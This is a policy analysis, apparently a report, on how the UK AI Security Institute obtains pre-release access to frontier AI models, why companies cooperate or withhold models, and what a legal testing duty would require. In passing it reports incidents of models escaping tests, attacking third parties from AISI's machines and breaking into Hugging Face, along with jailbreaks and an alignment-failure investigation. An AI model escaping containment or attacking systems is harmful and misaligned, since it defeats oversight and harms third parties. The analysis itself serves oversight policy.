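| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times | Yes, for the study published on 23 October |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Apparently not, according to Kelly; unconfirmed | Yes, for the same study |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not, according to Kelly; unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
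| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November (system card) | Yes, 10 to 13 November | Results published on 1 December |

Google DeepMind is missing from the table because reports of the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent company is American and has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May, so the same official reasoning could apply to Google DeepMind's models. The company's non-binding memorandum with Britain would not stop it from agreeing to a similar request from Washington.

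## Why companies keep cooperating and when they stop

A company has reason to keep giving AISI access to its models as long as it would lose more by stopping than it would gain. The loss would probably be modest, because British ministers have no penalty to impose and seem reluctant even to criticise companies they rely on. Research on pollution agreements and business regulation suggests that voluntary arrangements work best when a law is likely to follow if they fail. Britain came closest to threatening such a law in 2024, but the prospect has since faded.

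### What cooperation costs each side

The most predictable burden on a company is staff time. Its engineers have to set up special versions of the model, brief the testers and fix what the testers break, often when the company needs the same people for the launch.

Delay could cost far more, since a company that waited weeks for AISI to finish its fullest tests might lose customers to a rival. But the company sets the launch date, so it can avoid most of this cost by giving AISI only a few days to test.

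Companies also worry about leaks. AISI's staff know about several competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, and some staff may later work for one of those companies. The July 2026 incident added the danger that a company's model would attack third parties from AISI's own machines, which few people probably had in mind in 2023.

Embarrassing findings create extra work for companies as well as bad headlines. After the July incident, Anthropic ran its own investigation of Mythos 5. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a summary of the British study, argues that the findings matter beyond testing because people increasingly leave models unsupervised on long tasks. The findings are therefore awkward for a company that sells models for this kind of work.

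Apart from AISI's budget, the main drawback for the government is that it depends on access it doesn't control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's operating model centres on early access, and that the companies' goodwill is "no longer certain". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, yet Anthropic still withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain then feared the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

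Dependence on companies also makes it harder for ministers to speak openly. They have refused to tell MPs which companies share which models, so they give up the option of publicly pressuring a company that withholds one. When journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It did not address the missing model. Officials may have been trying to restore access privately, and a public complaint could have made that harder. But a company reading the reply would not conclude that withholding a model has serious consequences.

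### When withholding a model pays

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, shows how these benefits and drawbacks interact. Suppose a company launches a series of AI models. Each launch is a round in which the company can either share the model with AISI or withhold it.

A company that withholds access makes a one-time gain, *g*, such as launching faster or keeping a secret. In every later round it loses *l*, because it no longer gets AISI's reports of faults, the credit for being tested or as much goodwill from ministers. The staff time it saves is already subtracted from *l*.

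The company cares less about later rounds than about the present one. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round. If δ is 0.8, a loss of £1 at the next launch matters as much as a loss of 80p now, and a loss of £1 at the launch after that matters as much as 64p now. The future losses are therefore worth δ*l* + δ²*l* + δ³*l* and so on, which adds up to δ*l*/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays when the gain from withholding is no larger than this:

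*g* ≤ δ*l*/(1 − δ)

If *g* = 3 and *l* = 1, cooperation is worthwhile only when δ is at least 0.75, because at 0.75 the future losses from stopping are worth 3. A company with a δ of 0.8 would cooperate, since those losses would be worth 4. The values of *g* and *l* are only illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of either.

The calculation changes if there is also a 10% chance in each round that an outside power, such as the US government, ends the arrangement for good. After that, a company that withheld a model is no worse off than one that cooperated, because neither has any access left to lose. The company therefore multiplies δ by 0.9, which lowers it from 0.8 to 0.72. Its future losses from withholding a model are then worth about 2.57, less than the gain of 3, so it does better by withholding. In this example, a risk of just over 6% per round would be enough to make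 withholding the better choice.

Outside interference can therefore weaken cooperation even on launches where nobody interferes, if the company believes that the arrangement may not last. The September 2026 hold was less damaging than the example, because Washington reversed it 17 days after it became public, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. It also affected cooperation more directly. Anthropic had recently lost two products to an American order, so avoiding another order would have made *g* very large for that launch.

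The condition also assumes that a company that withholds one model suffers losses at every later launch. If δ is 0.8 and everyone forgives the company after one launch, its future losses are worth only 0.8. They would have to last seven launches to outweigh a gain of 3. In practice, AISI and Anthropic were studying Mythos 5.1 together within weeks of its launch. That was reasonable if Anthropic had acted under American pressure, and AISI had little to gain from refusing to test the company's next model, which would hurt the government at least as much as the company. A lasting penalty would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as customers, public opinion or the law.

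The calculation treats every launch as alike, but *g* is probably largest for the most capable models, because being first with those matters most. Cooperation could therefore fail on the models the government most wants to see. A company that expected its next model to win the race outright would also have little reason to care about later rounds. On the other hand, a company might want more outside scrutiny of a model that could do serious damage.

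A company can also cooperate only partly, for example by handing over a model three days before launch or by leaving its safeguards on during testing. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from an honest shortage of time, so the company may face few consequences. Partial cooperation is probably a more realistic danger than open refusal.

### Why a credible threat of law helps

Economists have studied a similar arrangement in pollution control, where companies agree to cut emissions although no law requires it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a bargain between a regulator and a polluter who both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. The company compares the cost of volunteering with the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by the chance that it will pass. Suppose a law would cost the company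 £10 million and the company puts the chance of it passing at 40%. The company should then accept voluntary measures costing up to £4 million.

Segerson and Miceli found that when only one company is involved, there is always a voluntary agreement that benefits both sides. The company generally cuts pollution more when legislation is more likely, and if the threat of legislation is strong enough, it may even cut pollution by the ideal amount.

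So an agreement can survive under a weak threat while requiring very little. If the same is true of AI, signed memoranda are poor evidence that companies are giving AISI much. Better evidence would be how many days of access AISI gets and how deep that access is.

The pollution literature also has real cases. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, cite German energy companies that made voluntary agreements under threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian agreements that followed threats to tax packaging. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's 2018 review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that several scholars think voluntary approaches are most effective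 when accompanied by a strong threat. But companies can have other reasons to volunteer, and Dawson and Segerson mention public goodwill and customers who prefer cleaner products. These resemble what AI companies gain from mentioning AISI.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) came to a similar conclusion, drawing partly on years of observing nursing home inspectors. They recommend a strategy known as tit-for-tat, in which a regulator starts with persuasion, gets tougher if a company cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. The strategy works best when the regulator has a range of penalties, from mild ones it uses often to severe ones, such as revoking a licence, that it hardly ever uses. Regulators can be gentler when companies believe severe penalties are possible.

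Companies have mixed motives for cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price control office during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. This was one official's impression of wartime price controls, so the percentages are not a precise guide to AI companies. But it is easy to imagine a similar middle group of AI companies, which would gladly cooperate unless a rival was getting away with not doing so.

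Their research also supports much of what AISI already does. Braithwaite saw nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, because managers thought the improvements were right or because the law required them. Treating these managers as cheats insults them and can turn a whole industry against its regulator. His earlier work with Brent Fisse on corporate scandals found that executives cared deeply about bad publicity even when it did little damage to profits. So a government that publicly named uncooperative companies might have more influence than its lack of legal powers suggests.

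Persuasion fails, though, with a company that cares only about profit and deals with the regulator just once, because that company has no future relationship to protect. The leading AI companies come back with every new model, so persuasion is more likely to work with them than with a newcomer that may have only one important launch.

In *Responsive Regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite also warns that money will capture and corrupt regulation if only the state and business take part, so he wants third parties such as citizens' groups involved. AISI and the companies settle most of their terms in private, so MPs and campaigners can seldom play that role. PauseAI's letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Google confirmed AISI's involvement only after PauseAI had begun organising the letter.

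### Whether Britain has made such a threat

The threat of legislation was most credible in the second half of 2024, when a newly elected Labour government said it planned to legislate. Early access to models improved that year, which is consistent with the idea that the threat encourages companies to cooperate, but may have had other causes.

The threat of legislation weakened as the promised bill failed to appear. Narayan argues that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, but that is a weak threat to a company deciding what to do about next month's launch, because ministers have not drafted a law. Reynolds weakened the threat further in December by rejecting mandatory testing. MPs are still pressing for legislation, so there is still some chance of a law.

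The theory doesn't fully explain why companies cooperate, because the leading ones kept sharing models after the threat had faded. They evidently had other reasons to cooperate, and doing so was only a small burden. Under the theory, though, a weak threat should lead to shallow cooperation more often than outright refusal, and AISI's short testing windows in 2026 fit that prediction. A rush to launch could also have shortened the windows, so they don't show which explanation is right.

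The American hold may be the best evidence that AI companies respond to threats from governments. The US government had shown that it could take a company's products off the market, and Anthropic appears to have gone along with a request that had no published legal force. A British law, or the prospect of one, might have given Anthropic a reason to resist, but that reason would have had to outweigh the risk of losing far more business in the United States.

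### How well AI companies keep voluntary commitments

Nobody appears to have scored companies on their promises to AISI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is a careful study of similar promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

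| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies AISI most needs are therefore among the better performers. The forum's members may be more conscientious, or may just have more staff to write and publish documents.

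Companies' scores varied greatly between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company wants customers to know. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These results fit the idea that companies keep the promises that also help them sell. But a company might sensibly keep quiet about good security, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy.

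Sharing information with governments is the indicator closest to AISI's work, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. Both got the point for their agreements to let the American institute test their models. Google scored zero, even though TIME's sources said it had given AISI an unreleased model by then. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. They acknowledge this, and argue that companies that make public promises should also disclose publicly how they keep them.

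Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the initial scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. The White House also didn't set up a system to monitor the commitments, so nobody can yet say with confidence how well companies kept many of them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The 2023 promise of "early or priority access" specified neither. If it had required, for example, access to an unprotected version of each model at least ten working days before launch, outsiders could have asked whether the company had provided it on time.

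The record on the 2024 Seoul commitments is also mixed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published the safety framework they had promised, even though this promise was easy to check.

### Companies outside the arrangement

All three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI, were among those that had published no framework. The Chinese government had not joined the parallel declaration between countries, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. No Chinese developer is known to give AISI models before release.

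Economists call a company a free rider if it enjoys the benefits of an agreement without sharing the costs. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved. Dawson and Segerson use a small example to show why an agreement can still work despite free riding. Two identical firms together emit 20 units of pollution, and the regulator wants to cut the total to 16. If the firms don't meet that target voluntarily, each will pay a tax of $4 per unit. The table shows the first firm's profit after any tax.

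| | Second firm takes part | Second firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First firm takes part | $96 | $84 |
| First firm doesn't | $100 | $64 |

Each firm would prefer the other to do all the work, because it would then earn $100 instead of the $96 it earns when they share the work. But if its rival refuses, a firm still earns more by acting alone ($84) than if neither acts ($64). The agreement therefore survives with one free rider, though the total cost is higher than if the two had shared the work. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12 units, a firm acting alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it has no reason to act.

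Similarly, if ministers are content as long as the three leading companies cooperate with AISI, other developers could escape a law without giving AISI anything. The three might still cooperate to avoid a law, but less willingly if AISI asked for much more than it does now. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a factory can make up for another's pollution by cutting more of its own, but testing OpenAI's models twice as thoroughly doesn't make an untested model safer.

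Chinese developers have little reason to worry about a British law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. It is particularly worried that Chinese open-weight models could spread widely through the economy, because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

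Open-weight models weaken one reason for the leading companies to cooperate. Criminals can get similar abilities from an open-weight model a few months after a leading company releases its own, so the company may wonder why it should spend weeks repairing its safeguards. Even so, the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

Competition from other American companies is a more convincing reason to skip testing to save time than competition from China. A week or two of testing would not erase an American company's lead of several months over Chinese rivals. But an American rival that skips the tests can launch sooner and keep its engineers on other work.

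So far, one company's absence has not led the others to leave. Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British tests, and OpenAI gave AISI its next Astra model in November. A single case can't show what would happen if a rival stayed out for a year. But an untested rival can make cooperation more valuable, because a company gains little credit for tests that everyone takes.

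AISI can download an open-weight model and publish what it finds without the developer's cooperation, as it did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. By cooperating before launch, a developer may be able to fix weaknesses before the public hears about them, when it might otherwise first learn of them from AISI's report.

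## Putting access on a legal footing

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had produced no bill, and the business secretary was arguing that a legal duty to submit models for testing would leave Britain worse off. A committee of MPs wants the state to have the power to require submission. Much would depend on how Parliament wrote the duty, especially how early a company would have to share a model and what would happen if the US government told it not to.

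### From promise to refusal

The last Conservative government did not rule out a law, but it set demanding conditions. *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes them. Ministers would legislate if existing protections were no longer adequate and they had found a targeted remedy, if they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. But Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, said in 2024 that the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

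In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, Labour promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models but listed no AI bill. The campaign group ControlAI notes that the government repeated its promise to make AISI a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for AI-led growth. At one stage the government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Making AISI a statutory body would have given it a firmer legal basis but would not by itself have required any company to share a model.

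Ministers later became less committal. When an MP asked in October 2025 about the effect of making pre-deployment testing compulsory, Narayan replied that AISI tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers. Asked a similar question in April 2026, Narayan said that the vast majority of AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. The approach works poorly for an unreleased frontier model, which has no users yet and so no particular regulator.

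Narayan gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. He defended the voluntary system but said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A government spokesperson conceded that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business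 committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The firmest legislative plan came on 12 October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Narayan promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The government would then learn what had already gone wrong, but AISI would not gain access to models before release. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warned that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as "frontier". Anyone drafting a duty to share models would face the same questions.

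Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter reports that she compared such access with safety assessments in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too.

Speaking on the BBC the next day, Reynolds rejected a legal duty. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that Britain would take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK set up a new regulator. The government prefers the international agreement that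 Burnham is seeking through the G20, though he has kept the option of introducing protections sooner.

The case for a law is now fairly strong under the conditions the Conservatives set. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British tests, so ministers can no longer be confident that every relevant company will cooperate, and AISI has no existing power to fall back on. But those conditions did not address Reynolds' objection that a law might reduce the access it was meant to protect.

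### What the MPs recommended

The committee behind *Guardrails for growth* has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, which gives the governing party a majority. On 13 October it questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that the companies were asked how they work with AISI.

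The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions on 18 November. It found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action "when public and company safety assessments differ". OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 despite AISI's repeated jailbreaks comes close to such a disagreement.

A power to obtain models would not have settled that disagreement, because several of the committee's ten gaps are connected. Britain has no agreed definition of an acceptable risk, so testers have no legal standard to judge a result against. Companies do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and nobody has to verify their safety claims independently. The government has no power to restrict or halt a release, even if the evidence is bad.

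The committee also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, along with stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The remaining gaps are incident reporting, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Without whistleblowers, AISI might never learn that a company had withheld a model or a test result from it.

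The committee proposes an AI Safety Bill, and its wider programme includes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A company under that duty decides for itself how to comply, and a court or regulator may judge its choices only after something has gone wrong, whereas a duty to share models lets the state examine a model beforehand. The committee thinks that no single approach, including legislation, is enough, and it also calls for digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

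#### Why a separate regulator

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. It says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and that both "must be protected". Separation could help, because an engineer is more likely to tell a tester about a suspected weakness if the tester cannot fine the company for it.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report safety problems, because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Under a similar division in Britain, AISI would test models and another body would set the rules and impose penalties.

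ControlAI proposes the opposite, making AISI itself an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. This would keep scarce experts in one place and let them act on what they find. With two bodies, Parliament would have to decide what AISI must pass on to the regulator. If AISI had to report everything, companies would treat it as part of the regulator, but if it reported nothing, the regulator would have to work without its findings. Parliament could require AISI to report only findings above an agreed level of danger, but that again depends on defining acceptable risk.

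Other parliamentarians also see a need for enforcement. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also examines testing by regulators before products reach the market. It focuses mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, which AISI does not test for.

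Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee report, so a formal response would be due in mid-January 2027. The nearest thing to one so far is the interview in which Reynolds refused the central proposal.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a binding power of this kind. Its AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

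Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do so when a company's documents do not show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline.

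A company that fails to provide access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Britain has no equivalent legal means of acting on what it learns from access.

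The EU AI Act gives the Commission weaker power over unreleased models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it sets no minimum period for the Commission to have access before launch. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice agreed to send the AI Office a safety report around the time of release, but a report is no substitute for testing the model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also found that the Act did not set minimum conditions for giving outside researchers access.

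The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, and there appears to be no public case yet of it forcing a company to give it access to a frontier model. The EU's cybersecurity agency does not hold the Article 92 power, so its lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in September was not a refusal under the Act. But if Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, was on the European market, the Commission could arguably have asked for the version without those safeguards.

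### What a British duty would have to specify

A law requiring only "access to frontier models" would be as vague as the promises made in 2023.

#### Which models, and when

A threshold based on training computation, like the EU's, is easy to check. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation, so a fixed number becomes a worse guide to danger every year. Defining the duty by what a model can do would be more accurate, but nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until someone has tested it. The law could use computation as a first filter and let a regulator add any model that performs close to the best current ones. It would also need a rule for updates, since companies now release new versions every few weeks.

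AISI's own methods suggest an access period of 20 working days, since its light and standard tests take at most that long when done one after the other. It had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. The 30 days that the White House proposed for its own voluntary process would be just long enough for both countries if they tested at the same time.

The testing period should start when the testers have the documentation and can use the model with its safeguards off. Companies keep adjusting a model until launch, so the law would have to specify which changes restart the period. Restarting it after every change would discourage companies from fixing faults the testers had just reported. It would make more sense to restart it only when a change makes the model substantially more capable.

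Even access 20 days before launch may be too late if the main danger comes from a company using a model internally to build the next one. Parliament could require access before wide internal use, but while it could enforce that fairly easily against work done in London, it could not in San Francisco.

#### Depth, and agents as well as models

The duty would need to cover versions of the model with and without safeguards, the model's written reasoning and, for the most serious tests, fine-tuning. It need not cover the weights, since officials concluded in 2023 that they could do without them. These details would go out of date quickly in an Act, so they belong in regulations or a code that ministers can revise.

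eWeek points out that any requirement would have to say whether evaluators test the bare model or an agent with tools, login details, network access and permission to run programs. A bare model can only produce text or other output. Once a company connects it to a browser and a customer's accounts, it can act. AISI needs to test both, because a test of the agent shows what customers will get, and a test of the bare model with AISI's own tools shows what someone else might build.

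Testing agents also creates a risk for the state. After July 2026, a company could reasonably object to giving an unprotected model to an organisation that had let one attack real people. A law requiring companies to provide access would therefore also need to require AISI to contain the models it tests, and to set out who pays if containment fails.

#### Secrecy and who gets access

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for security researchers who use models to find flaws. A law could give AISI access to a model without giving anyone else a copy or a login. Metreweli's proposal covers independent researchers, who would need different vetting and secrecy rules.

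Companies would want legal protection for their trade secrets. Once a tested model is on sale, a statute could still require AISI to publish that it tested the model, when it did so, and whether it had the full testing period.

#### Penalties and companies abroad

Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Byrne has argued, even though it cannot make a company in California obey British law everywhere. A fine would need to exceed what a company might gain by launching early. If the fine was hard to collect from an overseas company, a ban on British sales until testing was complete would still give the company a reason to comply.

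The table compares the present arrangement and the EU's with one possible British duty. The figures in the last column are illustrative.

| | Britain now | EU AI Act | Possible British duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those a company chooses to share | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; Commission can add others | Computation filter, plus any model near the frontier |
| Timing | Company decides | No fixed period before release | 20 working days before release |
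| Depth | Negotiated | API or other technical means, including source code | With and without safeguards, plus written reasoning |
| Agents | AISI often tests with tools | Access power refers to the model | Bare model and the company's agent products |
| Penalty for refusal | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fine, and no British sale until tested |
| Secrecy | Private agreements | Statutory confidentiality | Statutory confidentiality; dates of tests published |
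| Companies abroad | Goodwill, and Washington's consent | Covered if they sell in the EU | Covered if they sell in Britain |

No version of this duty would work well on an open-weight developer with no British business. Anyone in Britain could download its model the day it appeared, and AISI would have to start testing at the same time as everyone else.

### What a duty would add

The simplest argument for a legal duty is fairness between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend engineers' time on British tests, while the public doesn't know whether Meta or xAI does the same. A law would remove the advantage of staying out, at least for companies that sell in Britain. It need not burden small firms, because very few companies train models near the frontier.

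A duty would also make access depend less on a company's leadership and its current attitude. AISI could plan its staff and equipment around tests it knew were coming. But the most serious interruption so far came from the White House, which a British Act could not bind. If the US government issued a formal order against sharing, an American company would obey it and, if necessary, stop selling the model in Britain. A British duty would at least have given the companies a lawful reason to object to an informal request like September's.

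The third benefit, a power to act on findings, would need separate provisions, because a duty to share models gives the government information but no power to stop anything. Even if Britain banned sales of a dangerous hacking model, criminals elsewhere could still use it against a British hospital. The ban would protect the hospital only if the company fixed the model for all its customers to get the ban lifted. That is plausible, since Britain is one of OpenAI's largest markets, but far from certain.

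The committee also cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argues that people will not adopt technology they do not trust. That may be true in general, but an access duty would probably have little effect on adoption, because few customers choose an AI product based on whether a government tested it before release.

### What it could cost

People volunteer much of the useful information AISI gets, as Anthropic did with its list of known weaknesses in 2025. A law can make a company provide a model and answer written questions, but it can't make an engineer mention a hunch. Under a legal duty, companies might send lawyers to the meetings and supply only what the law required.

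Supporters of a legal duty can answer that it would only set a minimum, and that companies would still have reason to go further because they want faults found. That seems right for jailbreaks, which both the companies and the government want to find. It is less convincing for evidence that a model might be unsafe to release, because sharing that evidence could stop the launch. But companies have the same reason to withhold it under the voluntary system.

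Another objection is that Parliament moves too slowly for a technology whose benchmarks can go from impossible to easy in months. AISI has changed its tests repeatedly, which a voluntary body can do without asking anyone. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes continuing disagreement about the risks, their likelihood and how best to reduce them. These are good reasons not to write particular tests into an Act, but weaker reasons not to require access, because testers will need the model whichever tests they choose. The committee itself says regulation must become more flexible.

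The risk of American retaliation is harder to dismiss. According to press reports in December 2025, Washington paused its technology pact with Britain over trade disputes that included Britain's tax on digital services. A testing law aimed mostly at American companies could provoke a similar response, and Washington could easily take away AISI's early access. The main reply is that Britain lost access in September 2026 without having passed any such law, so keeping access voluntary does not protect it either. Still, a law could make another loss of access more likely.

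Companies might also release their models elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but did not offer it in Britain or most of Europe until February 2025. Such a delay would hurt British security teams in particular, since attackers abroad could already be using the new model.

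This is the best form of Reynolds' argument, but it depends on what the duty requires. Companies already give AISI days or weeks with many of their models, so a duty close to present practice would add little burden, and it would be odd to abandon millions of British customers over it. A duty to wait several months, or to accept a British veto, could give them a stronger reason to leave. The EU's rules have not driven the main American companies out of Europe, but the EU has several times as many consumers as Britain, so it can demand more.

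### Where the companies stand

Dario Amodei has gone further than most British advocates of a duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and give government the power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

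Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British tests less than three months earlier. A company that fears falling behind, or angering its own government, may skip a voluntary test and still prefer a rule that binds its rivals too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He has a point in that Anthropic already arranges a lot of outside testing, so a mandate would be less of a burden for it than for a newcomer. But the plan would also give the government power over Anthropic's own training, which suggests that holding back competitors is not the company's only aim.

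OpenAI's position has varied. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and that independent experts should audit them. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Altman and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slowdown, but that did not commit either of them to Amodei's November proposals.

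The companies' responses to actual rules are probably better evidence than their speeches. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required annual outside audits, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act.

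Signing was a way to show compliance with a law that already applied, so it does not mean that those companies would welcome a British law. They would probably resist a British duty least if it let AISI test models jointly with its American counterpart, as the two institutes did in 2024, and required separate British work only on what the joint tests did not cover.
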